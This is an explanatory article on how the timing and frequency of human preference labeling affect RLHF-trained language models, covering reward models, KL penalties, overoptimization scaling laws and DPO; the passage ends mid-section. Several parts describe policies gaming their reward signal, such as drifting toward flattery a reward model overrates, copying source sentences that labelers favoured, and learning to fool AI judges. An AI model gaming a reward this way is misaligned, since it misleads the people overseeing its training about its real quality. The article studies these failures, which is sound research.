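# How the timing and frequency of human labeling affects what iteratively trained models learn

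## How does human labeling fit into training, and what schedules are in use?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of what the models write. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, during pre-training. The resulting model continues documents fluently, but it also reproduces whatever was in them, and it does not behave like an assistant until developers train it further, in post-training. In RLHF, people compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict which response people would prefer, and developers use the second model's scores to train the first. They usually then repeat the process with new comparisons, because the first model now writes differently and nobody has judged its new responses.

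Developers who train a model over several rounds can collect every comparison before training begins (offline labeling), in separate batches between training runs (batched labeling), or throughout training (continuous labeling). A labeling schedule specifies how many comparisons people make, when they make them, and on which version of the model. The schedule determines which of the model's habits people see, so it could plausibly change the resulting model. That effect is hard to isolate because projects that label more often tend to differ from their predecessors in many other ways, including the number of labels and the skill of the people giving them.

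### The training loop

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set out the loop in a form that later projects largely kept. The OpenAI team trained a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$, to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It starts as a copy of the pretrained model, $\rho$.

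The loop starts when the policy produces several responses to one prompt and a labeler, a person paid by the developers, picks the best. This choice is called a preference label. Ziegler and colleagues asked for absolute scores in early trials, but people could not give fine-grained numbers consistently. They then had labelers choose among four responses at a time, so that each reading of a long article yielded more information. Most later projects show two responses.

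The labels then serve to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. Labels contain choices and no numbers, so fitting it requires a rule that connects the two. Almost everyone uses one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, give it in this form for two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

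The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point predicts a win in 73% of comparisons, and a lead of three points in 95%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the following quantity small on average, where $y_c$ is the response the labeler chose and $y_r$ the one the labeler rejected:

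$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The quantity is large when the rejected response has the higher score, so those labels change the scores most. Ziegler and colleagues used the same expression for four responses, with four terms in the denominator.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change its predictions. A score therefore has meaning only within the reward model that produced it, and a higher average score in a later round may reflect a new reward model rather than a better policy. To fix the scale, Ziegler and colleagues set the average score of the pretrained model's responses to zero.

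The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect one stable scale of quality. Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), rejects this assumption in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, arguing that preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on how the comparison is framed. He calls this a problem for any plan to "collect a label, train on it later repeatedly", and every schedule except a strictly continuous one does this to some degree. Dong and colleagues concede that the formula may miss much of what people want, but keep it because it has worked well enough in practice.

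Once there is a reward model, the policy can train without people. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of responses that score well. The method therefore needs far fewer human labels than responses. Ziegler and colleagues had the policy generate two million responses in a run and collected at most about 60,000 labels for any run.

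The danger is that the reward model is reliable only for responses like those that people judged. Ziegler and colleagues therefore optimized a modified reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the pretrained model. Suppose the policy has become 20 times as likely as the pretrained model to give a certain summary. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$, the setting for news articles, the summary's reward falls by about 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the pretrained model's. The penalty keeps the text coherent, varied and within the range where the reward model is reliable. In the style tasks, the team adjusted $\beta$ during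 training to hold the divergence near a chosen target.

A KL penalty slows the drift without ruling it out. The policy that does best under the modified reward has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is the pretrained model with its responses reweighted by score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of one point multiplies a response's odds against its rival by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The trained policy can therefore differ greatly from the one the labelers saw. It can also become overoptimized, meaning that the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that people would see falls. To correct this, developers sample responses from the new policy, collect labels on them and refit the reward model. A labeling round is one batch of labels on a fixed version of the policy, or on a fixed set of versions.

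Many projects simplify the loop. In rejection sampling, developers generate many responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest reward-model score and train the policy to imitate it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It rearranges the equation for $\pi^*$ to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, which lets developers train the policy directly on the pairs that people labeled.

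### Four rates behind the word "online"

Papers on RLHF often contrast "offline" with "online" training, but they use "online" for several arrangements. For Ziegler and colleagues, it meant that labelers judged the current policy's responses while training ran. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the word for Anthropic's roughly weekly rounds, and noted that this was unconventional because they trained a new model each time instead of continuing with the old one. In the "online" training of Dong and colleagues, the policy writes new responses in each iteration, and a preference model that the team trained beforehand on public datasets picks the winners instead of human labelers, because open-source projects can seldom pay for human feedback. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human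 Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes updating after every comparison from updating after a large batch, and calls only the latter "iterative RLHF".

These terms don't distinguish between four rates: how often developers change the model that writes the training responses, how often people label, how often developers retrain the reward model, and how often they release a model. The table lists these rates for five projects, including the chat models Meta described in *Llama 2* (2023) and their successor, Llama 3.

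| Project | Model writing the training responses changes | People label | Developers retrain the reward model | Developers release a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, continuous runs | At every PPO step | Throughout training | 19 times during training | Only smaller, offline-trained versions |
| Bai and colleagues | Throughout each run | In roughly weekly rounds, for about five weeks | Roughly weekly | Roughly weekly, to labelers only |
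| *Llama 2* | Once per version; at every step where PPO was in use | In weekly batches | Repeatedly, as batches arrived | Once, after five internal versions |
| Llama 3 | Once per round | In each of six rounds | Every round | After the last round |
| Dong and colleagues | Every iteration | Never during training | Never during training | After training |

These rates determine two kinds of freshness. Sample freshness depends on how recent a version of the policy wrote the training responses, whoever or whatever scores them. Label freshness depends on how recent a version wrote the responses that people judged. PPO with offline labels has the highest possible sample freshness, because the policy trains on responses it has just written, but its label freshness declines with every step. In DPO on human comparisons, the two are equal because the policy trains on the same responses that people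 judged. If an experiment finds an advantage for "online" training, the advantage may therefore come from fresh samples, fresh labels or both.

Strictly, "on-policy" describes responses from the current version of the policy, the one that the next update will change. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that people who buy labels use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

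### From continuous labels to batches

Ziegler and colleagues came closest to labeling without a pause. Their system fixed in advance how many labels it needed before the policy wrote its $n$-th response:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels before training, $N$ is the final number, and $N_\pi$ is the total number of responses in the run, two million. The curve rises fastest at the beginning, so three quarters of the labels to be collected during training were due by the halfway point. Training paused if labelers fell behind. The system also kept at least 1,000 requests open so that labelers never ran out of work, which meant that some labels arrived after the policy had changed.

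The reward model lagged further. In the summarization runs, the policy went through about 3,900 batches of 512 responses, while the team trained the reward model 20 times, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. Although labeling was continuous, nearly 200 batches passed on average between one reward model and the next.

The team stopped interleaving labeling with reward-model and policy training, although this had produced their best summaries. One of their three reasons was that all three processes ran in a single distributed system, so a bug in any part stopped everything. Another was that debugging was hard, because nobody could work on one component while the others kept changing. The engineers switched to offline runs to find a fault and then switched back.

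Their remaining reason was quality control. The labeling company, Scale AI, had to rebuild its checks to work at low latency, and they still often detected a drop in label quality only after a training run had ended. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. Labels were also hard to check because the task has no answer key. On four-way comparisons of Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with Scale's labelers 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

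The summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and labelers preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. They wrote that they had missed this failure because continuous collection made quality control harder. A pause between batches would have given them time to look, but it would not have corrected the instructions, which told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy and did not mention copying.

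Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in batches as a middle ground. Developers collect labels on the pretrained model's responses, fit the reward model, freeze it, and train the policy to the end. They then collect a new batch from the new policy and fit the next reward model on all the labels gathered so far. Developers can take as long as they need to check each batch, and engineers can work on the reward model separately. However, the labels become outdated during a run, because the policy trains from start to finish against judgments of its predecessor. Ziegler and colleagues argued for batches largely on grounds of engineering and supervision. They could cite only one piece of evidence that little would be lost, a simulation from earlier dialogue research in which batched and continuous training performed about equally well.

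Later projects also collected labels in batches, but at different intervals. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic worked in weekly rounds. They collected labels on several versions of the policy at once, because reinforcement learning narrows the range of what any one version writes.

For Llama 2, Meta collected human labels weekly and updated the policy less often. Labelers wrote a prompt, saw responses from two different model variants, chose one and marked how much better it was. They produced more than 1.4 million comparisons. Meta set aside 1,000 examples from each batch to test its reward models. It trained five successive versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, on fourteen deliveries of data, by Lambert's count. Its rule was to gather labels on the latest versions before each new round of tuning, so that the reward model would stay accurate on the responses it had to score.

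Meta developed Llama 3 through six rounds of labeling and training. After each round, labelers compared responses from several new models, two at a time, and could then edit the response they preferred. The models were trained with different data mixes and recipes, and some specialized in code or other subjects. Meta also made the prompts harder as the models improved, so the labels from the sixth round differ from those of the first in both their subject matter and the models that produced the responses.

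The reward model in this system trained on all the comparisons collected so far, while DPO, which updated the policy itself, used mainly the most recent batches. Labels too old for DPO could therefore still help the reward model score the policy's responses.

Meta used a quicker cycle for Llama 3's image-reading models. Labelers compared responses from a pool of the best recent models, which Meta refreshed every week. Meta dropped older batches of comparisons from DPO once they were sufficiently off-policy, for instance after the underlying pretrained model changed. The weekly refresh of the pool does not imply that Meta retrained the reward model or released anything each week.

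### The labeling company's calendar

Most developers buy labels from companies such as Scale AI instead of employing their own labelers, and the purchase terms shape the labeling schedule before developers consider what would help the model learn. Lambert's *Preference Data* gives the fullest public account of how developers buy labels.

A team buying human labels first has to find a supplier with capacity, and suppliers favor large budgets and well-known customers. After signing a contract, the two agree on instructions, which are often long documents full of corner cases. The team has to book work that is in demand, such as mathematics or coding, weeks ahead. Labeling companies plan their workforce much as AI laboratories plan their computing clusters, so a team that decides to delay labeling by a month to use a better model often can't get the labels then.

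A contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks, with a delivery every week. Buyer and supplier use the first deliveries to find out what the buyer wants and where the instructions are unclear, and the buyer discards a larger share of these batches for poor quality than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. Lambert warns that a team without a working training pipeline may reach the last weeks with no improvement, and then has to keep paying for comparisons between responses from models it no longer trusts. Larger contracts can differ greatly from this example.

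A project therefore gets fewer usable preference labels than its label budget, the total number it can afford, would suggest, and most of the loss is in the early batches. If a team buys six equal batches, more of its usable labels will come from the later ones. If the team has been updating the policy between batches, those later labels also describe newer versions of it. A model trained mostly on late labels could then be better because the labels describe more recent versions of the policy, or because the labelers had become better at the task.

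Practical scheduling may also explain the number of rounds in published recipes. In a 2024 article in his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert counted five preference rounds for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron 340B. He thought the rounds were mostly a practical matter, because labeling companies deliver data in installments and small training runs reveal problems before the whole budget is spent. He estimated, partly from rumor, that Meta spent $10–20 million or more on preference data. If he is right about the rounds, their use by leading developers is weak evidence that they make better models, since the developers might have worked that way anyway.

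### Human labels in 2026

It is uncertain how much of post-training still relies on human labels, because the leading developers disclose little about their data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as "currently the dominant technique" for aligning language models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers rely on it heavily and that there is little transparency about the process. Both statements are background to arguments about the role of people's preferences, and given the secrecy, neither can be based on a count of labels.

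People who build post-training pipelines give human labels a smaller role. In a June 2026 conversation, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers, a colleague from Ai2, reviewed developers' published recipes. Lambert thought some human preference data was probably still in use, but said, "I would guess that synthetic has a much bigger role". In his account, reward models are also still used but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. He writes in his textbook that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

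Published training recipes have moved away from relying entirely on human labels. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) begins with the 2022 pipeline, which used only human demonstrations and comparisons. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek centered the training of its R1 model on large-scale reinforcement learning with checkable answers. By 2026, several developers, including DeepSeek and Nvidia, were training ten or more specialist models and then teaching a single general model to match the relevant specialist, token by token, on responses the general model had written itself. No person labels anything in that last step, but human preferences can still enter through the specialists, some of which are trained with older recipes.

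Tasks whose answers can be checked automatically don't need a human labeler. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists the usual checks: solvers for mathematics, test suites for code and proof checkers for logic. Label freshness hardly matters for these tasks, because a test suite applies the same standard whichever version of the policy wrote the program. No comparable check exists for tone, tact or the usefulness of advice.

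AI feedback can replace some of this human labeling. A language model compares two responses in the labeler's place, often using a written list of principles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a survey unconnected with Lambert's book, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI judge does. An AI judge is cheap and can label responses at any hour and from any version of the policy. However, its biases and overconfidence carry over into the labels, and it can become unreliable on responses unlike those it was built for. Reward models need fresh labels because they have the same weakness.

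People still label data for training. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from Nvidia, more than 6,400 labelers in 77 countries and regions compared responses, and three to five of them judged each sample. Timbers noted that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super kept a traditional RLHF stage and gained a great deal from it. He suspected that other developers had dropped such stages as much because of fashion as because of careful testing. Some of the spending on labeling has moved to other human work. Lambert's textbook mentions writing prompts and setting problems at the limit of what models can do.

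Researchers now also study how to divide labeling between people and AI models. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a limited number of human labels for selected comparisons and an AI model's probabilities for the rest, then trains on both together with DPO. With this approach, developers can collect AI judgments as often as they like, so the human labeling schedule determines how often they check those judgments against people's preferences.

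## Why do labels go out of date as the model changes?

A preference label records one person's choice between two responses. As the policy changes, it gradually stops producing responses like those two, so the label becomes less useful even though the choice is no less valid than before. The reward model then has to score kinds of responses that few people have judged, and training favors the ones the reward model overrates.

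### How optimization finds the errors

Developers train a reward model by reducing its average error over the labeled comparisons. A kind of response that appears in only one of a thousand comparisons has almost no effect on that average, so the reward model becomes most accurate on responses that were common when people gave the labels. It scores other responses by extrapolating from features that happened to go along with people's choices. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the labeled data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, even though extra length eventually stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to apologies.

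Such errors do little damage while the overrated responses stay rare. Optimization makes them common, because it raises the probability of any response with a high score, deserved or not. Recall that under the optimal policy, $\pi^*$, a response's new probability is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a number $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for the score, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\rho) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the average penalized reward of any policy $\pi$ leaves

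$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect of the penalty strength $\beta$ with points on a plane, where people prefer points farther to the right. With a strong penalty, the policy shifts somewhat to the right and keeps the shape of the original distribution. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy moves right without limit and the original shape disappears.

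### A worked example

Suppose a policy answers a question in one of three ways. Plain answers have a true value of 0, detailed answers 1 and flattering answers −1. At first, 80% of the policy's answers are plain, 19.9% are detailed and 0.1% are flattering. The reward model scores plain and detailed answers correctly, but it gives flattering answers 1.5 instead of −1.

With $\beta = 0.25$, the formula multiplies the share of plain answers by 1, the share of detailed answers by $e^4$ (about 55) and the share of flattering answers by $e^6$ (about 403). The products are 0.8, 10.87 and 0.40, which add up to 12.07, so the new share of flattering answers is 0.40/12.07, or 3.3%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multipliers for detailed and flattering answers grow to about 22,000 and 3.3 million.

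| Stage | Plain | Detailed | Flattering | Mean score | Mean true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 6.6% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.01% | 57% | 43% | 1.21 | 0.15 | 3.2 |

By the middle stage, flattery is 33 times as common as at the start, but the policy is much better because detailed answers have replaced plain ones. Further optimization raises the mean score by another 0.26 but lowers the true value by 0.72, so a team that watched only the score would think the policy was still improving.

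If the team collects 1,000 comparisons, labelers see 2,000 responses. At the start, about 2 of these would be flattering, and roughly one such batch in seven would contain no flattering responses. Two examples could also easily mislead the reward model. If each appears beside a plain answer, the Bradley–Terry formula gives flattery a 27% chance of winning each comparison and a 7% chance of winning both. The reward model could therefore acquire its error even if the labelers were careful.

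A batch of the same size from the middle stage would contain about 67 flattering responses, about 60 of them paired with a detailed one. The faulty reward model predicts that flattery will win about 37 of those 60 comparisons, but by the true values, people would choose it in about 7. This gap is enough evidence to correct the score. With flattery scored at −1, optimization at $\beta = 0.1$ would give a true value of almost exactly 1.

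The original labels were still right about plain and detailed answers at every stage. They contained too little information about flattery, but this mattered only once the policy had moved toward it. In this sense, whether labels are out of date depends on how far the policy has moved, not on how much time has passed. If a team leaves its policy unchanged for a year, the old labels still cover what it writes, but a few hours of training with a weak penalty can make them outdated.

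Labels can also go out of date with calendar time because people change their minds. *Controllable AI* (2026) discusses a method that handles this drift by giving older labels exponentially less weight. The method kept working in tests where standard DPO degraded. A team that discounts labels by date would still miss the problem in the example, where nobody's preferences changed.

### Early labels in games and simulated robots

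The clearest early test of timing is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Labelers compared clips of the programs' behavior, each one or two seconds long. A reward model learned from these comparisons while the programs trained on its rewards, so the labelers kept seeing new clips as the behavior changed.

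The team removed parts of this system one at a time to see which mattered. In one test, called "no online queries", the reward model learned only from clips gathered at the beginning of training. This test held more fixed than most experiments on labeling schedules do. It used as many labels as the full system, 700 for the robots and 5,500 for the games. A computer supplied the labels by checking which clip had earned more true reward, so tired or changing labelers cannot explain the result.

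Programs trained with only early labels performed poorly. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never tried to win any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explained that the situations the program encountered had changed, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model could learn from those clips that losing a point is bad, but hardly anything about winning one.

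The size of the effect may be different for language models, because these programs started with random actions and had to change almost completely, while a pretrained language model already writes competent answers. The results are also averages of only three to five runs.

In the full system, the labeling rate fell in inverse proportion to the number of training steps completed, so each doubling of the training time received about the same number of labels. The team wanted the reward model to be good from the start but also to adapt as the program reached new situations. Human contractors followed this schedule only roughly. Progress on one robot, Hopper, was irregular because a contractor had departed from the schedule. The team also suspected that uneven labeling in the Atari games had concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

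### Measuring how far a policy can move

Tracking the same effect in a language model would require people to judge its responses at many points during training, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the team kept for testing. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimized a policy against each of them. It could then use the gold model to score the policy's responses at any point. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

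The gold score followed a simple curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

and for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one,

$$R(d) = d\,(a' - b'd)$$

The constants depend on the reward model and its training data. They are $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the paper, but $\beta$ already stands for the KL penalty here. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

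The first curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where its slope is zero. The gain disappears at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is always about 2.7 times as far. A small decrease in $b$ can therefore keep labels useful for much longer. With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$. Gao and colleagues attribute $b$ mostly to the reward model's failures on responses unlike its training data. They found that $b$ fell smoothly as reward models grew, which allowed the policy to move farther before it got worse.

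More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

These experiments support measuring a label's age by distance. When the team varied the strength of the KL penalty, policies moved at different speeds, but those at the same distance had about the same gold score. The penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early, although the team cautions that this result may depend on its training settings. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Within a single run without a penalty, counting steps is therefore a fair substitute for measuring distance.

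KL divergence is a less reliable guide across methods. Reinforcement learning increased the divergence much more than best-of-$n$ sampling did for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The divergence can also grow harmlessly when a policy changes in ways unrelated to quality, and a small, targeted change can alter the policy's behavior a great deal.

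The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments instead of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a simple quadratic.

All these studies use a gold model in place of human labelers, and none tests whether people would agree with it. Gao and colleagues point out that labelers may choose responses that only appear to be what they want, and their experiments cannot detect this.

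### Can more of the same labels help?

If rare responses cause the trouble, a larger first batch should contain more of them. It would, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on what a fixed set of comparisons can achieve:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$\Delta$ is the average gain in true reward, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible responses, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain is limited because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels cannot guide the policy to anything better than the best of those. The best of many random draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

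The distance a policy should move therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of labels. With ten times as many labels, it should move about 2.3 units of KL divergence further. If every labeled response were relevant to the prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the limit on the gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted curve fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, though a plain logarithm fitted the smallest model almost as well. The proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without any information about their quality. Labels on a later policy break this assumption because optimization has shifted the policy's responses toward those that people seemed to like. The limit therefore applies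 to offline labeling, and the paper leaves labeling that adapts to earlier results for future work.

Even an unlimited number of old labels may not be enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) compares the reward model that best fits the starting policy's responses with the one that best fits the current policy's. By definition, the first can't fit current responses better than the second. The two differ when a reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. Such a model can't be accurate on every response, and training on old labels makes it fit the old responses at the expense of others. A reward model without this limitation could in principle learn the right score for every response, given enough labels. In practice, the number of possible responses grows exponentially with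 their length, so, as Xiong and colleagues argue, no fixed dataset can cover them all.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to make old labels useful for longer by reweighting them. Each comparison counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy, $\pi_i$, is to write both responses than the starting policy, $\pi_1$, was:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)}$$

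In the worked example, reweighting would make a comparison between flattery and a detailed answer count about 150 times as much at the middle stage as at the start. A comparison between two plain answers would count less than a hundredth as much. Reweighting makes better use of the few flattering responses that people have judged, but it can't help if the first batch contained none.

In summarization tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, again judged by a gold model, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 63% with standard PPO to 74%, without new labels. Much of the gain may have come from another change, measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 60% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 72%. To keep the weights stable, the team also had to weaken them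 so much that a comparison that had become a million times less likely lost only about 1% of its weight. Fresh labels remain the more direct remedy, although Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that repeated rounds reduce overoptimization without eliminating it.

### Do larger or newer reward models age more slowly?

Reward models have improved greatly since 2022, but the usual tests provide little information about how accurate they remain as the policy they train changes. Benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses, often from other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that this accuracy can be a misleading guide to how well a reward model judges the responses the policy currently writes. The benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy is necessary for good RLHF training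 but not sufficient.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied AI judges that give their verdicts as text. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and each stayed fixed while a policy learned to write stories from its verdicts. The policy wrote new stories at every step, so the samples were always fresh, but the judge's training data became steadily less relevant. Larger judges generally trained better policies, even among judges larger than the policy.

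Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed tests than judges that answered immediately, but they were usually worse for training. Policies trained by the quick judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight comparisons. From their peak to the end of training, these policies lost an average of 60 points on a chess-style rating scale, while policies trained by reasoning judges lost 130. For one reasoning judge, an earlier version with 79% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82%.

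Policy size also mattered. Under reasoning judges, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps, while the largest peaked at around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both results could be true if larger policies move farther with each step. A labeling schedule set in steps would then give a larger model staler labels.

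Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They found that policies exploited judges that did not reason, even one with 14 billion parameters. Policies trained with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters earned high ratings from the gold judge, but they did so partly by learning to fool AI judges, including the gold one.

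The gold judge in Raychev and colleagues' experiment answered immediately, while the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment reasoned first. In both experiments, the judges that worked the same way as the gold judge did better. Their advantage may therefore come more from sharing the gold judge's blind spots than from going out of date more slowly. When Raychev and colleagues had a different AI model compare some of the stories, the quick judges' policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle the question.

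A judge can stay accurate while the policy changes, at least when answers are plainly right or wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's rewards to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on questions with an answer key that the judge never saw. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so it never overstated that accuracy. The run was short, though, and a correct answer remains correct however the policy words it. There is no such fixed standard for the value of a detailed or flattering answer.

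Evidence from human labels comes from Meta's work on chat characters for its social apps. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the accuracy of four reward models, each trained on all the labels available by a certain date in 2024, on four successive batches. These are the results for comparisons on fixed conversations:

| Reward model's labels end | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
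|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 18 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 18 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 29 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

By the next batch, less than four weeks later, the September model's accuracy had fallen most of the way to 50%, the level expected from guessing, and it hardly changed after that. Training on a new batch restored accuracy on that batch without reducing it on earlier ones. Being newer helped little by itself, since the October model was no better than the September one on the November and December labels.

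The September model did no worse in December than in October. It would have done worse if its labels had gone out of date steadily with time, or steadily as the policy changed, assuming the policy kept moving away from the one that was labeled. The sudden drop suggests that each batch had its own peculiarities, perhaps because the users, characters and product features had changed along with the policy. Part of the gap may also be because models usually do better when tested on the same batch they were trained on.

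The same project shows that an outdated reward model can make a product worse. The reward model trained on user conversations scored the twelfth version of the chat model above the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high figure. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored it higher in only 43.7%. In a live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta has since treated disagreement between the two reward models as a warning, and it aims to keep the win rate at about 60% and below 65%. These checks can help developers notice before release that a policy may be producing responses its labels don't cover, although the threshold is based on only a few versions of one product.

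## How much does it matter that responses come from the current model?

A new labeling round improves both label freshness and sample freshness. Researchers can separate the two effects by scoring every response with the same reward model or automatic answer check instead of human labels, and varying only the age of the policy version that writes the responses. A difference between two such runs comes from sample freshness, because the scoring standard stays the same.

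### How DPO learns from a pair of responses

Much of this research uses DPO, whose formula accepts pairs of responses from any source. DPO takes the earlier expression for a response's score, $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\rho) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$. In the Bradley–Terry formula, $Z(x)$ then cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. The loss for one pair is

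$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is usually the policy as it was before training.

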